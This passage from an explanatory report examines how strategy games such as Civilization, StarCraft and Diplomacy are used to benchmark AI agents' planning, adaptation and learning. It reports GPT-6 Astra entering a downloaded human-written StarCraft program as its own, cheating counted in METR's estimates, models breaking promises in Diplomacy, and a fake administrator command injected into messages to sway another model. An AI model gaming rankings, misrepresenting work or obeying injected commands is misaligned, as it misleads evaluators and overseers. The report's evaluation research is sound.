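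Giving each player a single strength rating is also a simplification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed to a science victory in nearly 90% of its games, and it usually held two seats in a game, one with each version of the harness. Chen and colleagues point out that the two were therefore competing for the same victory and lowering each other's chances. Sonnet's rating might have been different if most of its opponents had pursued conquest.

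### How the models did

The seven models and two harnesses made 14 combinations. Four had ratings statistically level with that of the built-in AI's strategist (1500): Kimi-K2.5 (1503), Qwen-3.5 (1496) and MiniMax-M2.5 (1491) with one harness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1497) with the other. The remaining ten had lower ratings, and no combination was consistently better than the built-in AI. All 14 beat the null agent.

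"Level" here means that the data showed no clear difference between the models and the built-in AI, though they may not be equally good. The result is still respectable, because volunteers have been improving the built-in AI's rules for more than a decade, while the models had only a short set of instructions and no memory of earlier games.

The null agent's rating is probably the most informative. This agent chooses its technologies and policies at random and is rated 161 points below the built-in AI, yet it would still finish ahead of the built-in AI about 28% of the time. Much of a player's success must therefore depend on execution, which is the same for every player. This leaves a fairly narrow range in which better strategy can raise a player's rating, at least until a model does clearly better than the built-in AI.

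Some combinations did much better when pursuing a particular kind of victory. Kimi-K2.5 reached a rating of 1612 when it was mainly trying to conquer its rivals. But that rating comes from only 17 games, and a model may be more likely to go to war when it already has a strong army, so it's hard to say whether the rating reflects skill at conquest or skill at recognizing when conquest is easy.

A rating can take 50 to 60 games to settle. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding one player's games to the calculation one at a time, in the order they were played. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked from the full report, its rating settled near 1500 within 20 games. With the same harness, a few strong early results pushed Qwen-3.5's rating up to about 1550, but it fell to about 1450 after 20 games and about 1425 after 50 or 60. Its early rating made it look better than the built-in AI, when it was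 clearly worse. Kimi-K2.5's rating fluctuated until about 40 games and settled at 1436 after 50 to 60.

So a rating needs roughly 20 to 60 games to settle, depending on the model, and even that may be too few. A rating that stops changing has settled only for those opponents and that kind of map, and the researchers say that Sonnet's results may still have been changing, because they could afford only 28 games for each version. The Civilization VI study did not separate its four models, and by this standard its 23 games were unlikely to do so.

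### The score belongs to the model and its harness

The two harnesses in the Civilization V study give a model the same tools for setting strategy but present the game differently. In the simple version, the model reads the full report on its cities, armies and recent events each turn. In the other, a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, first condenses these parts of the report into short briefings on the military, the economy and diplomacy. The weaker model is instructed to stick to the facts and never suggest a course of action, but the main model can tell it what to focus on next time.

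| Model | Rating with the full report | Rating with briefings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 | −99 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 | +67 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 1421 | 1496 | +75 |

Sonnet was the best of these three models by 61 points when given the full report, and the worst by 98 when given briefings. A researcher who had tried only one format would have recommended Sonnet or ranked it last, depending on which one they tried.

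It isn't clear why this happened. Models that often gave the helper instructions tended to gain more from it, but Sonnet, which also did this often, got worse. Perhaps Sonnet was better at using the details that the briefings left out, while those details had overwhelmed the others. Sonnet's figures also come from fewer games, so the size of its drop is less certain than that of the others' gains. But the changes are hard to dismiss because they are about as large as the differences between the models.

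The effect can be much larger in other games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test.

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. With the standard harness, the model has to decide what to write down, and it carries only these notes forward. The other harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations instead of dropping them. The whole test also cost less with this harness, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because the model didn't have to keep redoing its reasoning.

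Those two headline figures are the best result for each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting. At the same setting, the gap could be wider. With low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with OpenAI's. The effect of more reasoning also depended on the harness, as it made a great deal of difference with the standard one and almost none with OpenAI's.

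ARC Prize decided to publish both scores because the one from the standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the tools its maker intended. McPheeters chose the second option for his StarCraft test, in which each model works in its own company's software, so his ranking is a ranking of products. Plomecka and colleagues treat a model with a changed harness as a new competitor with its own rating, which seems the most honest way to rank them.

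A company that gives an agent its customer accounts will use its own software, not a harness built for Civilization, to show the agent emails, store notes and limit what it can do. If condensed reports can move Sonnet from the top of a group to the bottom in the game, then a game rating may be a poor guide to how the same model performs in different software, even if the job needs exactly the same abilities. Testing the model with the harness it will have at work would avoid this problem, but few harnesses for office work can run Civilization.

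A model's score also depends on how well it uses the interface to the game. In the Civilization V study, a model expresses much of its strategy by setting weights, without being told exactly what an "offense" weight of 75 will make the built-in AI do. The researchers saw models change a weight slightly, watch the result and adjust. That skill is useful, but a model with a good plan and a poor understanding of the weights will get a lower rating than its plan deserves.

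### What the runs cost

Repeating enough games with enough harnesses is expensive. Chen and colleagues put the cost of using the models at $10,497 before discounts, and each game took about 24 hours on a rented computer. With the full report, one seat in one game cost about 65 cents for GPT-OSS-120B and about $52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet played so few games because of its cost. It filled about 3% of the models' seats but accounted for 23% of the bill.

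The best models of late 2026 cost more than Sonnet did. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). If one of them read and wrote as many tokens as Sonnet did, a seat would cost about $172 per game. Sixty games with a single harness would cost about $10,300, almost as much as the whole Civilization V study.

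Having the model play the whole game can cost even more. Andrews and colleagues paid between $31 and $229 for each game of Civilization VI, which took two to eight hours. At those rates, 60 games would cost between about $1,900 and $13,700 for each model and take five to 20 days on one computer.

Some of this expense is avoidable. Plomecka and colleagues initially plan the same number of matches for every pair of models. Once they are more than 95% confident which model is stronger, they reduce the number of matches left to play, and they reduce it further as their confidence grows. They report that this saved about 62% of the games. But two models of nearly equal strength still have to play all their matches, and a buyer choosing between the current leading models is likely to be comparing such a pair.

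Cost may be one reason why published results for Civilization lag so far behind the newest models. As of early December 2026, the most recent models with published results in Civilization itself appear to be the four in the Civilization VI study, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. No results seem to have appeared for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or any version of Claude Fable. These newer models may well play better than the built-in AI, given how quickly models have improved at other games, but nobody has yet published games that would show it.

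## Planning over a long horizon

A task can be long because it has many steps, takes a lot of time, or involves decisions that take a long time to have their effects, and only the last clearly calls for planning. People who call Civilization a test of long-term planning usually point to how long a game lasts, which doesn't by itself show that the game requires planning.

Civilization has many steps, but a task can have many steps and need very little planning. METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour maths problems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts these as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because each problem can be solved without thinking about the others.

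Agents in the Civilization VI study finished in two to eight hours, although the game's calendar covers about six thousand years. No agent had to keep a commitment over months of real time.

The most demanding feature of Civilization is the delay between a decision and its effect, which this report calls the *payoff delay*. *Terra Nova* (McInroe, 2025) describes a research environment modelled on Civilization V in which improving a piece of land pays off at once, a new building might pay off after 20 turns, and the benefits of a good city site might take hundreds of turns to appear.

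### When a second city pays off

A delayed payoff can make a good decision look bad. In a simple invented example, two players each have one city that produces 10 units a turn. Over the first ten turns, one player spends 100 units on a settler and founds a second city, while the other spends 100 units on soldiers. After that, both spend everything on buildings. Neither player attacks. The new city produces 2 units a turn for its first ten turns, 4 for the next ten, and so on up to 10. The score is one point for every 10 units spent on soldiers and buildings, plus two points for the second city. Real games involve the same kind of trade-off.

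| Turn | Score of the player with the army | Score of the player with two cities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 14 |
| 30 | 30 | 28 |
| 34 | 34 | 34.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 44 |
| 60 | 60 | 82 |

The player with two cities starts eight points behind and takes the lead on turn 34, when the new city has produced 84 units, worth 8.4 points. Until then, anyone judging by score would have preferred the player with the army.

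A player has to look 34 turns ahead, not 300, to get this decision right. A very long game could consist mostly of decisions like this one, so a game's length is a poor measure of how much foresight it requires.

The answer also depends on the assumptions. If the new city grew half as fast, it would not put its owner ahead until turn 46. The army would be the better choice if the game ended on turn 30, and might be if a neighbour attacked on turn 15. A player can also make the right choice without looking ahead. For example, an agent that follows the playbook's timetable in the Civilization VI study benefits from planning that somebody else did.

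### How often the score misleads

Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, measured how often the current score points the wrong way. They compare two positions, A and B, and call the pair a "scoreboard trap" if:

score now (A) > score now (B), but final outcome (A) < final outcome (B)

To estimate the outcome of a position in Freeciv, they saved the game, had the built-in AI play it to the end eight times, and averaged the player's final scores. They counted a pair only if the two averages differed by more than twice their combined standard error, which removes most differences due to luck. They did much the same for seven other games, with 20 to 100 replays per position.

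| Game | Score a player can see | Pairs in which it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race | 8.1% |
| Catan | Public victory points | 14.4% |
| Chess | Value of the pieces | 16.0% |
| Hearts | Penalty points so far | 17.7% |
| Freeciv | In-game score | 26% |
| 2048 (a number puzzle) | Running score | 31.2% |
| Go on a small board | Area held | 38.8% |
| Othello | Number of discs | 68.2% |

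The percentages show how misleading each game's score is, not how much planning the game needs. A player can avoid being misled by ignoring the score. Othello comes last in the table because the number of discs is a very poor guide to who will win, as regular players know. Ranking the games by planning on this basis would put 2048 above chess, though few people would say it takes more foresight.

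In Freeciv, the score is misleading mostly early in the game. It misleads in 55% of pairs in the first tenth, so always preferring the higher score would be slightly worse than tossing a coin. In the last tenth, it misleads in 8% of pairs.

Some of this might be due to differences between maps, since the paired positions came from different games. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared games that began from the same saved position, with the same map and opponents, so they differed mainly in what the agent did. The score was misleading in 23% of pairs between turns 10 and 29, in roughly 20% up to turn 69, and in 7% to 10% after that. This is the best evidence that agents' own choices create the traps, but it isn't conclusive. Each position in this comparison was played out only once, so a leader who lost may have been unlucky or played badly later.

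Language models are poor at spotting these traps. Liu and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra, which of two positions would turn out better. The models were right on 77–82% of ordinary pairs but only 26–34% of the misleading ones, which suggests that they mostly followed the score. Warning the leading models that the score could mislead raised their accuracy on the misleading pairs to only 32–38%.

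The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge which of two positions would do better. It learned from 10,800 pairs, each labelled with the position that actually did better. It chose correctly on 77.5% of misleading pairs, in which the higher-scoring position did worse, and on 87.8% of ordinary ones. If 26 in every 100 pairs were misleading, it would get about 85 right, compared with 74 for always picking the higher score and about 69 for GPT-6 Astra.

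The size of this advantage is uncertain. Liu and colleagues report that the judge was 1.3 to 2 times as accurate as the other models on misleading pairs, but their percentages work out to 2.3 to 3 times. Their margin of error is wide enough that the judge may have no advantage over GPT-6 Astra. But learning from real outcomes clearly helped. When they trained two judges on the same smaller set of pairs, the one that learned from replays got 61% of misleading pairs right, and the one that learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's opinions got 39%.

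Finally, Liu and colleagues used the judge to train an agent, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, to play Freeciv. The agent learned by trial and error, with a reward after each decision based on how much the judge's estimate of its position had risen. For comparison, they trained other agents on the current score or on the final score alone. All the agents practised first on the last 20 turns of a game, then on the last 40, the last 80 and the full 120.

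The judge helped most in the stage with 80 turns left, where it raised the agent's average final score by 8.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the final-score reward and 0.8 for the current-score reward. It helped little at the start of the game, when it could hardly tell good positions from bad ones. The researchers therefore also tried mixed rewards, starting with one of the simpler rewards and switching to the judge at around turn 35.

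Over full games, though, the trained agents had similar scores. Training on the best mixed reward led to an average final score of 23.4, compared with 23.3 for the current score, 23.2 for the final score and 21.3 for the judge alone. All of them did far better than the untrained model, which scored 7.4. An agent trained to raise its current score therefore played about as well as one trained to look further ahead. This counts against the idea that Freeciv rewards foresight, at least in games of 120 turns against the built-in AI. A small model may be too weak to use better guidance, but it's also possible that a player who keeps the score rising usually does well enough.

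### Dividing one budget among six uses

Planning requires a player to recognize good investments and decide how much to spend on them. In Freeciv, technology, government, diplomacy, cities, civilian units and military units all compete for what the cities produce. *SAGA*, a Freeciv harness from June 2026, is meant to help language models divide these resources. Its developers argue that a model that plans everything in one go overreacts to urgent events, such as an approaching army, and neglects granaries and marketplaces.

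SAGA divides the work of playing among several components. Ordinary software turns map coordinates into short sentences about which units are near, in which direction, and whether they are a threat. A planner reads a summary of the game, looks up details when it needs them, and writes separate orders for different areas. Six specialist controllers, all running on the same language model with different instructions, then choose the individual actions. Because the orders are separate, the system can change its military orders after an attack without cancelling the order for a library. Every six turns, or sooner in an emergency, it checks its progress and sets new goals, such as producing three settlers and two granaries within ten turns.

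SAGA's developers compared it with five other harnesses, all using the model Doubao-Seed-1.8. Each played ten games of 150 turns on the same map against two built-in opponents. SAGA had the highest average score, 60.7 against 47.8 for the next best, but a gap of that size could be luck (p = 0.06). It clearly beat all five on only one measure, the number of buildings, where it averaged 16.3 and no other harness averaged more than 7.5.

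They then removed one part of SAGA at a time:

| Version | Score | Technologies | Buildings | Military strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.7 | 13.4 | 16.3 | 59.3 |
| Without map descriptions | 45.3 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 38.3 |
| Without look-up tools | 30.9 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 30.0 |
| Without regular goals | 45.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 67.5 |

The version without regular goals is the most informative about planning. It had the strongest army but less than half the technologies, because it abandoned lines of research midway and switched production before buildings were complete. But removing the look-up tools lowered the score more, so access to information seems to have mattered at least as much as goals. The developers didn't directly test their main explanation for neglected investment, because they didn't try a version that merged the separate orders into a single plan.

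Separate orders did not always prevent neglect either. In one of SAGA's two lowest-scoring games, its main cities kept producing unnecessary units instead of marketplaces. In the other, SAGA spent so long defending against barbarians that its research stalled.

SAGA also shows how hard it is to tell whose planning a game score measures. With GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, it averaged 51.2 over five games, higher than any of the other harnesses scored with the stronger model. People had written the six-turn schedule, the list of areas and the strategic advice in each controller's instructions, so part of the planning was theirs.

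### Planning or optimization

The case for Civilization as a test of planning is that some kinds of short-sighted play do badly in it. Early in a game, the position that looks better is often worse, and an agent without lasting goals builds soldiers and leaves its research half done. The player also has to choose which kind of victory to pursue. McInroe points out that investment in a science victory brings a player no closer to a cultural or diplomatic one, so switching late wastes much of the earlier effort.

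The case against using the game as a test of long-term planning is that it gives players much of the information a planner at work has to find out. The rules are known, so a player can look up what a library takes to build and what it adds, and work out how soon it will make up for the resources spent, whereas a shopkeeper can't look up how many customers a second shop will attract. The game also has a last turn, so a player can stop building things that won't bring a return in time. And the ways to win are written down, but a project manager may discover halfway through that the client wanted something else.

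With known rules, a fixed endpoint and a known objective, planning can become *optimization*, which means searching for the moves that achieve a given goal most efficiently. Deep Blue was extremely good at this in chess, but it could not make open-ended decisions such as whether a business should open a second shop.

This objection is strong, but it doesn't rule out Civilization as a test. Much of the game is hidden and there are far too many options to check, so even pure optimization takes judgement about which few to consider. Some jobs also have clear rules, deadlines and objectives, such as scheduling deliveries for a warehouse. Civilization is probably more like those jobs than like deciding what a new product should do.

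A game result can overstate a model's planning ability if the model is recalling a known opening, or understate it if the model makes plans but doesn't carry them out, as agents in the Civilization VI study sometimes did.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR takes a different approach to measuring how long a task an agent can handle. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an agent has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

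ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and α and β are numbers estimated from the agent's results. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If α were 4 and β were 0.5, with *t* in minutes, the 50% horizon would be 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same agent's 80% horizon would be about 37 minutes, so a time horizon means little without its success rate.

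These horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally because its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The newest models are too capable for the test to measure well. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. The estimates also depend on how cheating is counted. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. Statistical choices also affect the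 estimates. METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models continued to improve rapidly on work that a computer can check, but did worse where success was a matter of judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

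Even human working time is an inconsistent measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from two to 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also note that 29% of the task lengths are experts' estimates, because METR had no valid measurements for those tasks.

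METR cautions against reading a horizon as how much of a job an agent can do. A two-hour task is one that would take a newcomer two hours, but an employee who knows the project might be much faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and mostly involve software, and METR expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work.

Results from real work support this caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon for this work would therefore be roughly two or three hours, well short of METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The writer Ramez Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that horizons from tidy benchmark tasks badly overstate what agents can do at work.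 The comparison is rough because the tasks and the ways of estimating their length differ, but he is probably right that the benchmark horizons are too long for real work.

### Why 300 turns can't be converted into hours

METR can express difficulty in hours because it knows how long people need for each task, and tasks that take people longer are usually harder for agents too. This doesn't work for Civilization, where the length of a game depends mostly on its rules and on how quickly somebody wins. A beginner who loses on turn 300 may have played for as many hours as an expert who wins on turn 300. Stronger opponents would make winning much harder but wouldn't necessarily make the game longer.

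Turns also vary in length, since a player might give three orders on turn 5 and a hundred on turn 250. If a skilled player averaged two minutes a turn, 300 turns would take ten hours. The game still wouldn't be a ten-hour task in METR's sense, because METR's tasks are single pieces of work that people can't easily split up. A second player could take over the road-building without knowing much about the overall strategy, but not the choice of which victory to pursue. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of a game consists of each kind of decision.

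Converting the payoff delay from turns into time has the same problem. In the example of the two openings, the second city takes 24 turns to put its owner ahead. That is 48 minutes at two minutes a turn, or almost a thousand years on the game's calendar, where an early turn lasts 40 years. Neither figure helps predict how an agent would decide whether to hire someone who will need three months to become useful.

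## Adapting to opponents and learning from play

A strategy game can test three different abilities: beating an opponent whose way of playing never changes, adjusting to an opponent who adjusts in return, and improving with experience, so that the tenth game goes better than the first. For example, a player choosing between a second city and an army has to consider what the neighbours will do, and may already know from earlier games against them. A win against the built-in AI shows only that a player can beat a fixed opponent.

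### Beating a fixed opponent

Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Someone who always chooses paper will win half the rounds and lose a quarter, however long they play. They don't need to watch the program, or even work out the strategy themselves if someone tells them. Always choosing paper would soon fail against a person, who would switch to scissors.

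The built-in AI in Civilization is far more complicated, but it has a similar weakness. It reacts during a game, for example by building soldiers when a neighbour attacks, but it follows the same rules in every game and retains nothing from earlier ones. The agents in the Civilization VI study faced only opponents of this kind. A win shows that an agent's approach worked against those rules, but the agent might not have changed its approach if a rival had learned to counter it.

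An approach that somebody else chose in advance can greatly improve an agent's results. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had language models play Diplomacy, in which seven powers compete for 34 supply centres in Europe and a player needs 18 to win. They noticed that the models left too many of their armies standing still. Devstral-Small, a small model, won three of ten games as France with the original instructions and nine of ten with new ones that urged it to attack. The researchers had corrected a weakness they spotted in its play, without teaching it to read its opponents.

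### Why a rating depends on the pool

Playing against other models instead of the built-in AI makes a test harder to beat with a single strategy, but a model's rating then depends on which models are in the pool. Suppose there are three styles of play, and each beats one of the others 80% of the time. Rushers, who attack early, beat builders, who invest in growth. Builders beat defenders, and defenders beat rushers. Two players with the same style have an even chance. The table shows how often each style would win against two invented pools of ten opponents.

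| Style | Six builders, two defenders, two rushers | Six defenders, two builders, two rushers |
|---|---|---|
| Rusher | 62% | 38% |
| Builder | 50% | 62% |
| Defender | 38% | 50% |

The rusher comes first in one pool and last in the other without playing any differently. A single Elo rating can't represent this.

A whole pool of opponents can also be weak. In the 171 matches of Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench*, AI agents commanded armies in StarCraft: Brood War, a game that doesn't pause while they think. OpenAI's Astra won all 18 of its matches at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Fable won 15 of 18, but Swerdlow concluded that no model played above beginner level. After watching the games, he predicts that a human beginner could have won every one with a "photon rush", which means building cannons next to the enemy's base early on. The recordings give good reason for this prediction.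 The agents sent soldiers into defended bases one or two at a time, and one run of Grok 4.6 issued only six batches of commands in 43 minutes.

Some of the winning tactics probably worked only because the opponents were slow. OpenAI's agents often sent a single worker across the map to attack the other side's workers, and the opposing agent would spend dozens of seconds deciding how to respond and do nothing else. This tactic raises an agent's rating in these games, although an experienced person would quickly deal with the worker.

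A pool can include stronger outside opponents to make its ratings easier to interpret. McPheeters's StarSkirmish, in which models write programs that play StarCraft, includes programs written by people. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly tied as the best AI-written programs but ranked below Stardust, the best human-written one, according to Adnkronos' *GPT-6 Astra perde a StarCraft e, per vincere, decide di barare*. Astra then downloaded Stardust and entered it as its own program. Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026) reports that McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code, and that a few hours later Astra's own program could beat opponents in the top category. If he hadn't noticed the swap, the ranking would have credited Astra with the work of Stardust's author.

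### Opponents that respond

Diplomacy is a better test of adaptation than Civilization against the built-in AI because players negotiate before every move and then submit their orders at the same time, so each player has to guess which promises the others will keep.

Duffy and colleagues compared models from 2025 by having each play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small. Each game ended by the game year 1925, with up to three rounds of negotiation at a time. A player's score was the sum of the year it reached, the supply centres it held and, if it won, the years left. France would score 1937 for surviving to 1925 with 12 centres, and 1953 for winning in 1915 with 18.

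Larger models generally scored higher, and their ranking correlated at 0.65 with a popular ranking based on people's votes for chatbot answers. Identical opponents made the comparison fair, but the main score measures only how well each model did against one small model. The researchers list this as a limitation, along with the fact that every model played France.

They also looked for signs of adaptation. Kimi-K2 was aggressive towards weak opponents and more restrained against strong ones, which they suggest might mean that it formed some understanding of the players it faced. This is a reasonable guess, but the position on the board could also explain it, since a player losing to stronger rivals has good reason to be polite even if it hasn't worked out how they think. In most of the models studied, hostile language was strongly associated with poor relations between the powers, so tone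 seems to depend heavily on how the game is going.

A method from the same study could help separate the two explanations. It replays one saved moment of a game 30 to 120 times under different conditions, using about an eightieth of the tokens that whole games would need. If researchers replaced weak opponents with strong ones on the same board, a change in Kimi-K2's behaviour would be much better evidence that it was adapting to its opponents.

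Talking to opponents may also hold a strong player back. o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2 without negotiation (p = 0.021), but only 0.65 points more when negotiation was allowed, a gap that could easily be luck (p = 0.79). Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory.

The study's figures on betrayal are less certain. In eight games per model, GPT-4o picked out promises from the negotiations and judged whether the player kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. Models broke promises to support an ally or join an attack most often, and promises to stay neutral less often. Some of these betrayals were probably mistakes rather than calculated deceit, because the judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders that models submitted.

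The persuasion experiment gives another reason not to treat success against one opponent as general skill. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and had Mistral-Small play those powers. One tactic they gave Turkey was to insert a fake administrator's command into its messages, ordering the recipient to obey. This improved relations in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for lying, while appeals to reason or fairness did little. The trick worked because Mistral-Small was gullible, and a more careful opponent might have ignored it.

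*From Winning to Understanding* (2026) takes a broader approach with Red Alert, a game in which players build bases and armies in real time. Six models act as commanders in 30-minute matches. They issue a limited number of general orders, which ordinary software carries out in the same way for every model. The benchmark varies the rules and the opponents' styles so that a model can't rely on one approach. It also has the models play each other and tests whether they follow instructions, such as surrounding the enemy. No model was best at everything, and some that managed an economy well coordinated combat poorly. This design gives better evidence of adaptation than repeated wins against one built-in AI because it can show where a model's usual approach stops working.

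How much adapting to opponents matters depends on the job. Most people an agent would deal with at work want it to succeed. A colleague who receives a confusing request will usually ask what it means rather than exploit it. An agent that maintains software or prepares reports may rarely need to outwit anybody. But a supplier negotiating a contract wants a higher price, competitors respond when a company cuts its prices, and criminals change their methods once a bank learns to block them. For these jobs, a test against opponents who never adapt leaves out a large part of the difficulty.

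Diplomacy is only a rough model of a business negotiation. A player can win by breaking a promise at the right moment, but a buyer who does this may be sued and will need to find another supplier.

### Skill or a remembered guide

*Contamination* is the presence of a test's content or solutions in a model's training data. It is a serious worry with Civilization because players have spent decades writing guides to the series, covering which civilization to choose, when to found cities and how to exploit the built-in AI. A model that has learned from these guides may open a game well without working anything out, just as a chess player can play a memorized opening.

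Researchers can check whether a model is planning or repeating a guide by changing the game so that the usual advice is wrong. In the example of the two openings, founding the second city is the right choice in a game of 40 turns, but not if the city grows half as fast. A model that plans should change its decision when told about the slower growth, while one that is repeating a guide may found the city anyway. Researchers could also rename technologies while keeping their effects, since a guide to "Bronze Working" is less help if the technology has an unfamiliar name.

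If a model wins at Civilization because it has read a lot about the game, the win may be a fair measure of its skill at Civilization, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a company whose problems nobody has written about. Recall isn't cheating, and knowledge is valuable at work too, which is why people expect accountants to remember tax rules. But knowing Civilization doesn't help with work such as preparing a tax return.

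Epoch AI tried to measure the effect of prior knowledge in its test based on Slay the Spire, a game in which players build a deck of cards and fight their way up a tower. The original is nearly a decade old and models know a lot about it, so Epoch also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, at the hardest setting of each game, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and the best human players win an estimated 95% of runs there, compared with 85% in the original. Still, Astra won about a fifth as often as those players in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel.

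This is good evidence that Astra does more than remember a guide to the original game. Prior knowledge may still have helped, though, since a sequel usually keeps many ideas from the first game.

The results also show how quickly a game can stop distinguishing between the leading models. By October, Astra was winning 98% of its runs at the original's basic setting, which leading models had struggled to beat in April. At the hardest setting, only Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol won a substantial share of their runs.

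### Learning an unfamiliar game

Another way to avoid contamination is to choose a game that few people have written about and measure improvement instead of the score itself. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced such a test, EBR-bench, in July. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. A person takes two to four hours to play through the part that Epoch uses, and can take dozens to master the game. Nearly all of the game is on cards, so a model doesn't need to understand pictures well.

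Each agent played the same opening section 10 or 30 times. It had the rulebook, a searchable list of cards and a map, and it could keep notes between playthroughs. Epoch told it that only the last fifth of its playthroughs would count, so it could use the others to experiment. The maximum score was 21 objectives, and an experienced human player had completed 20.

In July, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat, well below that player's. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher level, and Epoch found no sign that they learned more from practice than the older models had.

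Looking at how the agents played helps explain this. In most games, damage reduces a player's health points. In Earthborne Rangers it is called fatigue, and it removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty, so the remaining cards are the player's health, time and resources all at once. Epoch's figures fit a simple formula, which assumes that a player with a 24-card deck also uses one card per round:

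rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The agents therefore had about half as many rounds as the expert to complete objectives. They often pursued an objective without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that caused fatigue, and repeated play did little to change this.

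The agents also experimented too little to learn much from practice, and an employee who trained this way would have the same problem. Before each playthrough, a player builds a deck, and Epoch estimates that the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. Even a crude classification gives 32 types of deck, but each agent used a single type for at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some never changed type. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended several practice playthroughs as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

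Epoch then gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. This raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, which Epoch called modest because the guide was close to an answer key. Poor notes were therefore only part of the problem, since the agents also struggled to act on good advice. However, Epoch later wrote a more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions, and it helped more.

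Generality Labs, an organization that reviews benchmarks, raised a different objection in an outside audit. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the auditors praised the game itself in July but argued that the setup made learning harder than necessary. The agents can retain lessons only through their notes and through automatic summaries that replace the older parts of a long conversation. The auditors found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant stories, and they suggested making agents reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it wants to measure whether a model does this without being told.

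Epoch is right that an employee who needs a reminder to tidy their notes is less useful than one who doesn't, but the memory settings also affect the scores a good deal. GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives, when Epoch made it summarize its conversation sooner. That is about as much as the first strategy guide added. The same change lowered Claude Fable 5's score by about 2.5 objectives.

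To measure learning more directly, Epoch began comparing two kinds of run. In one, an agent has eight practice playthroughs and then two that count. In the other, it has only the two that count and knows that it must do well at once. The *learning score* is the difference:

learning score = best score after practice − best score without practice

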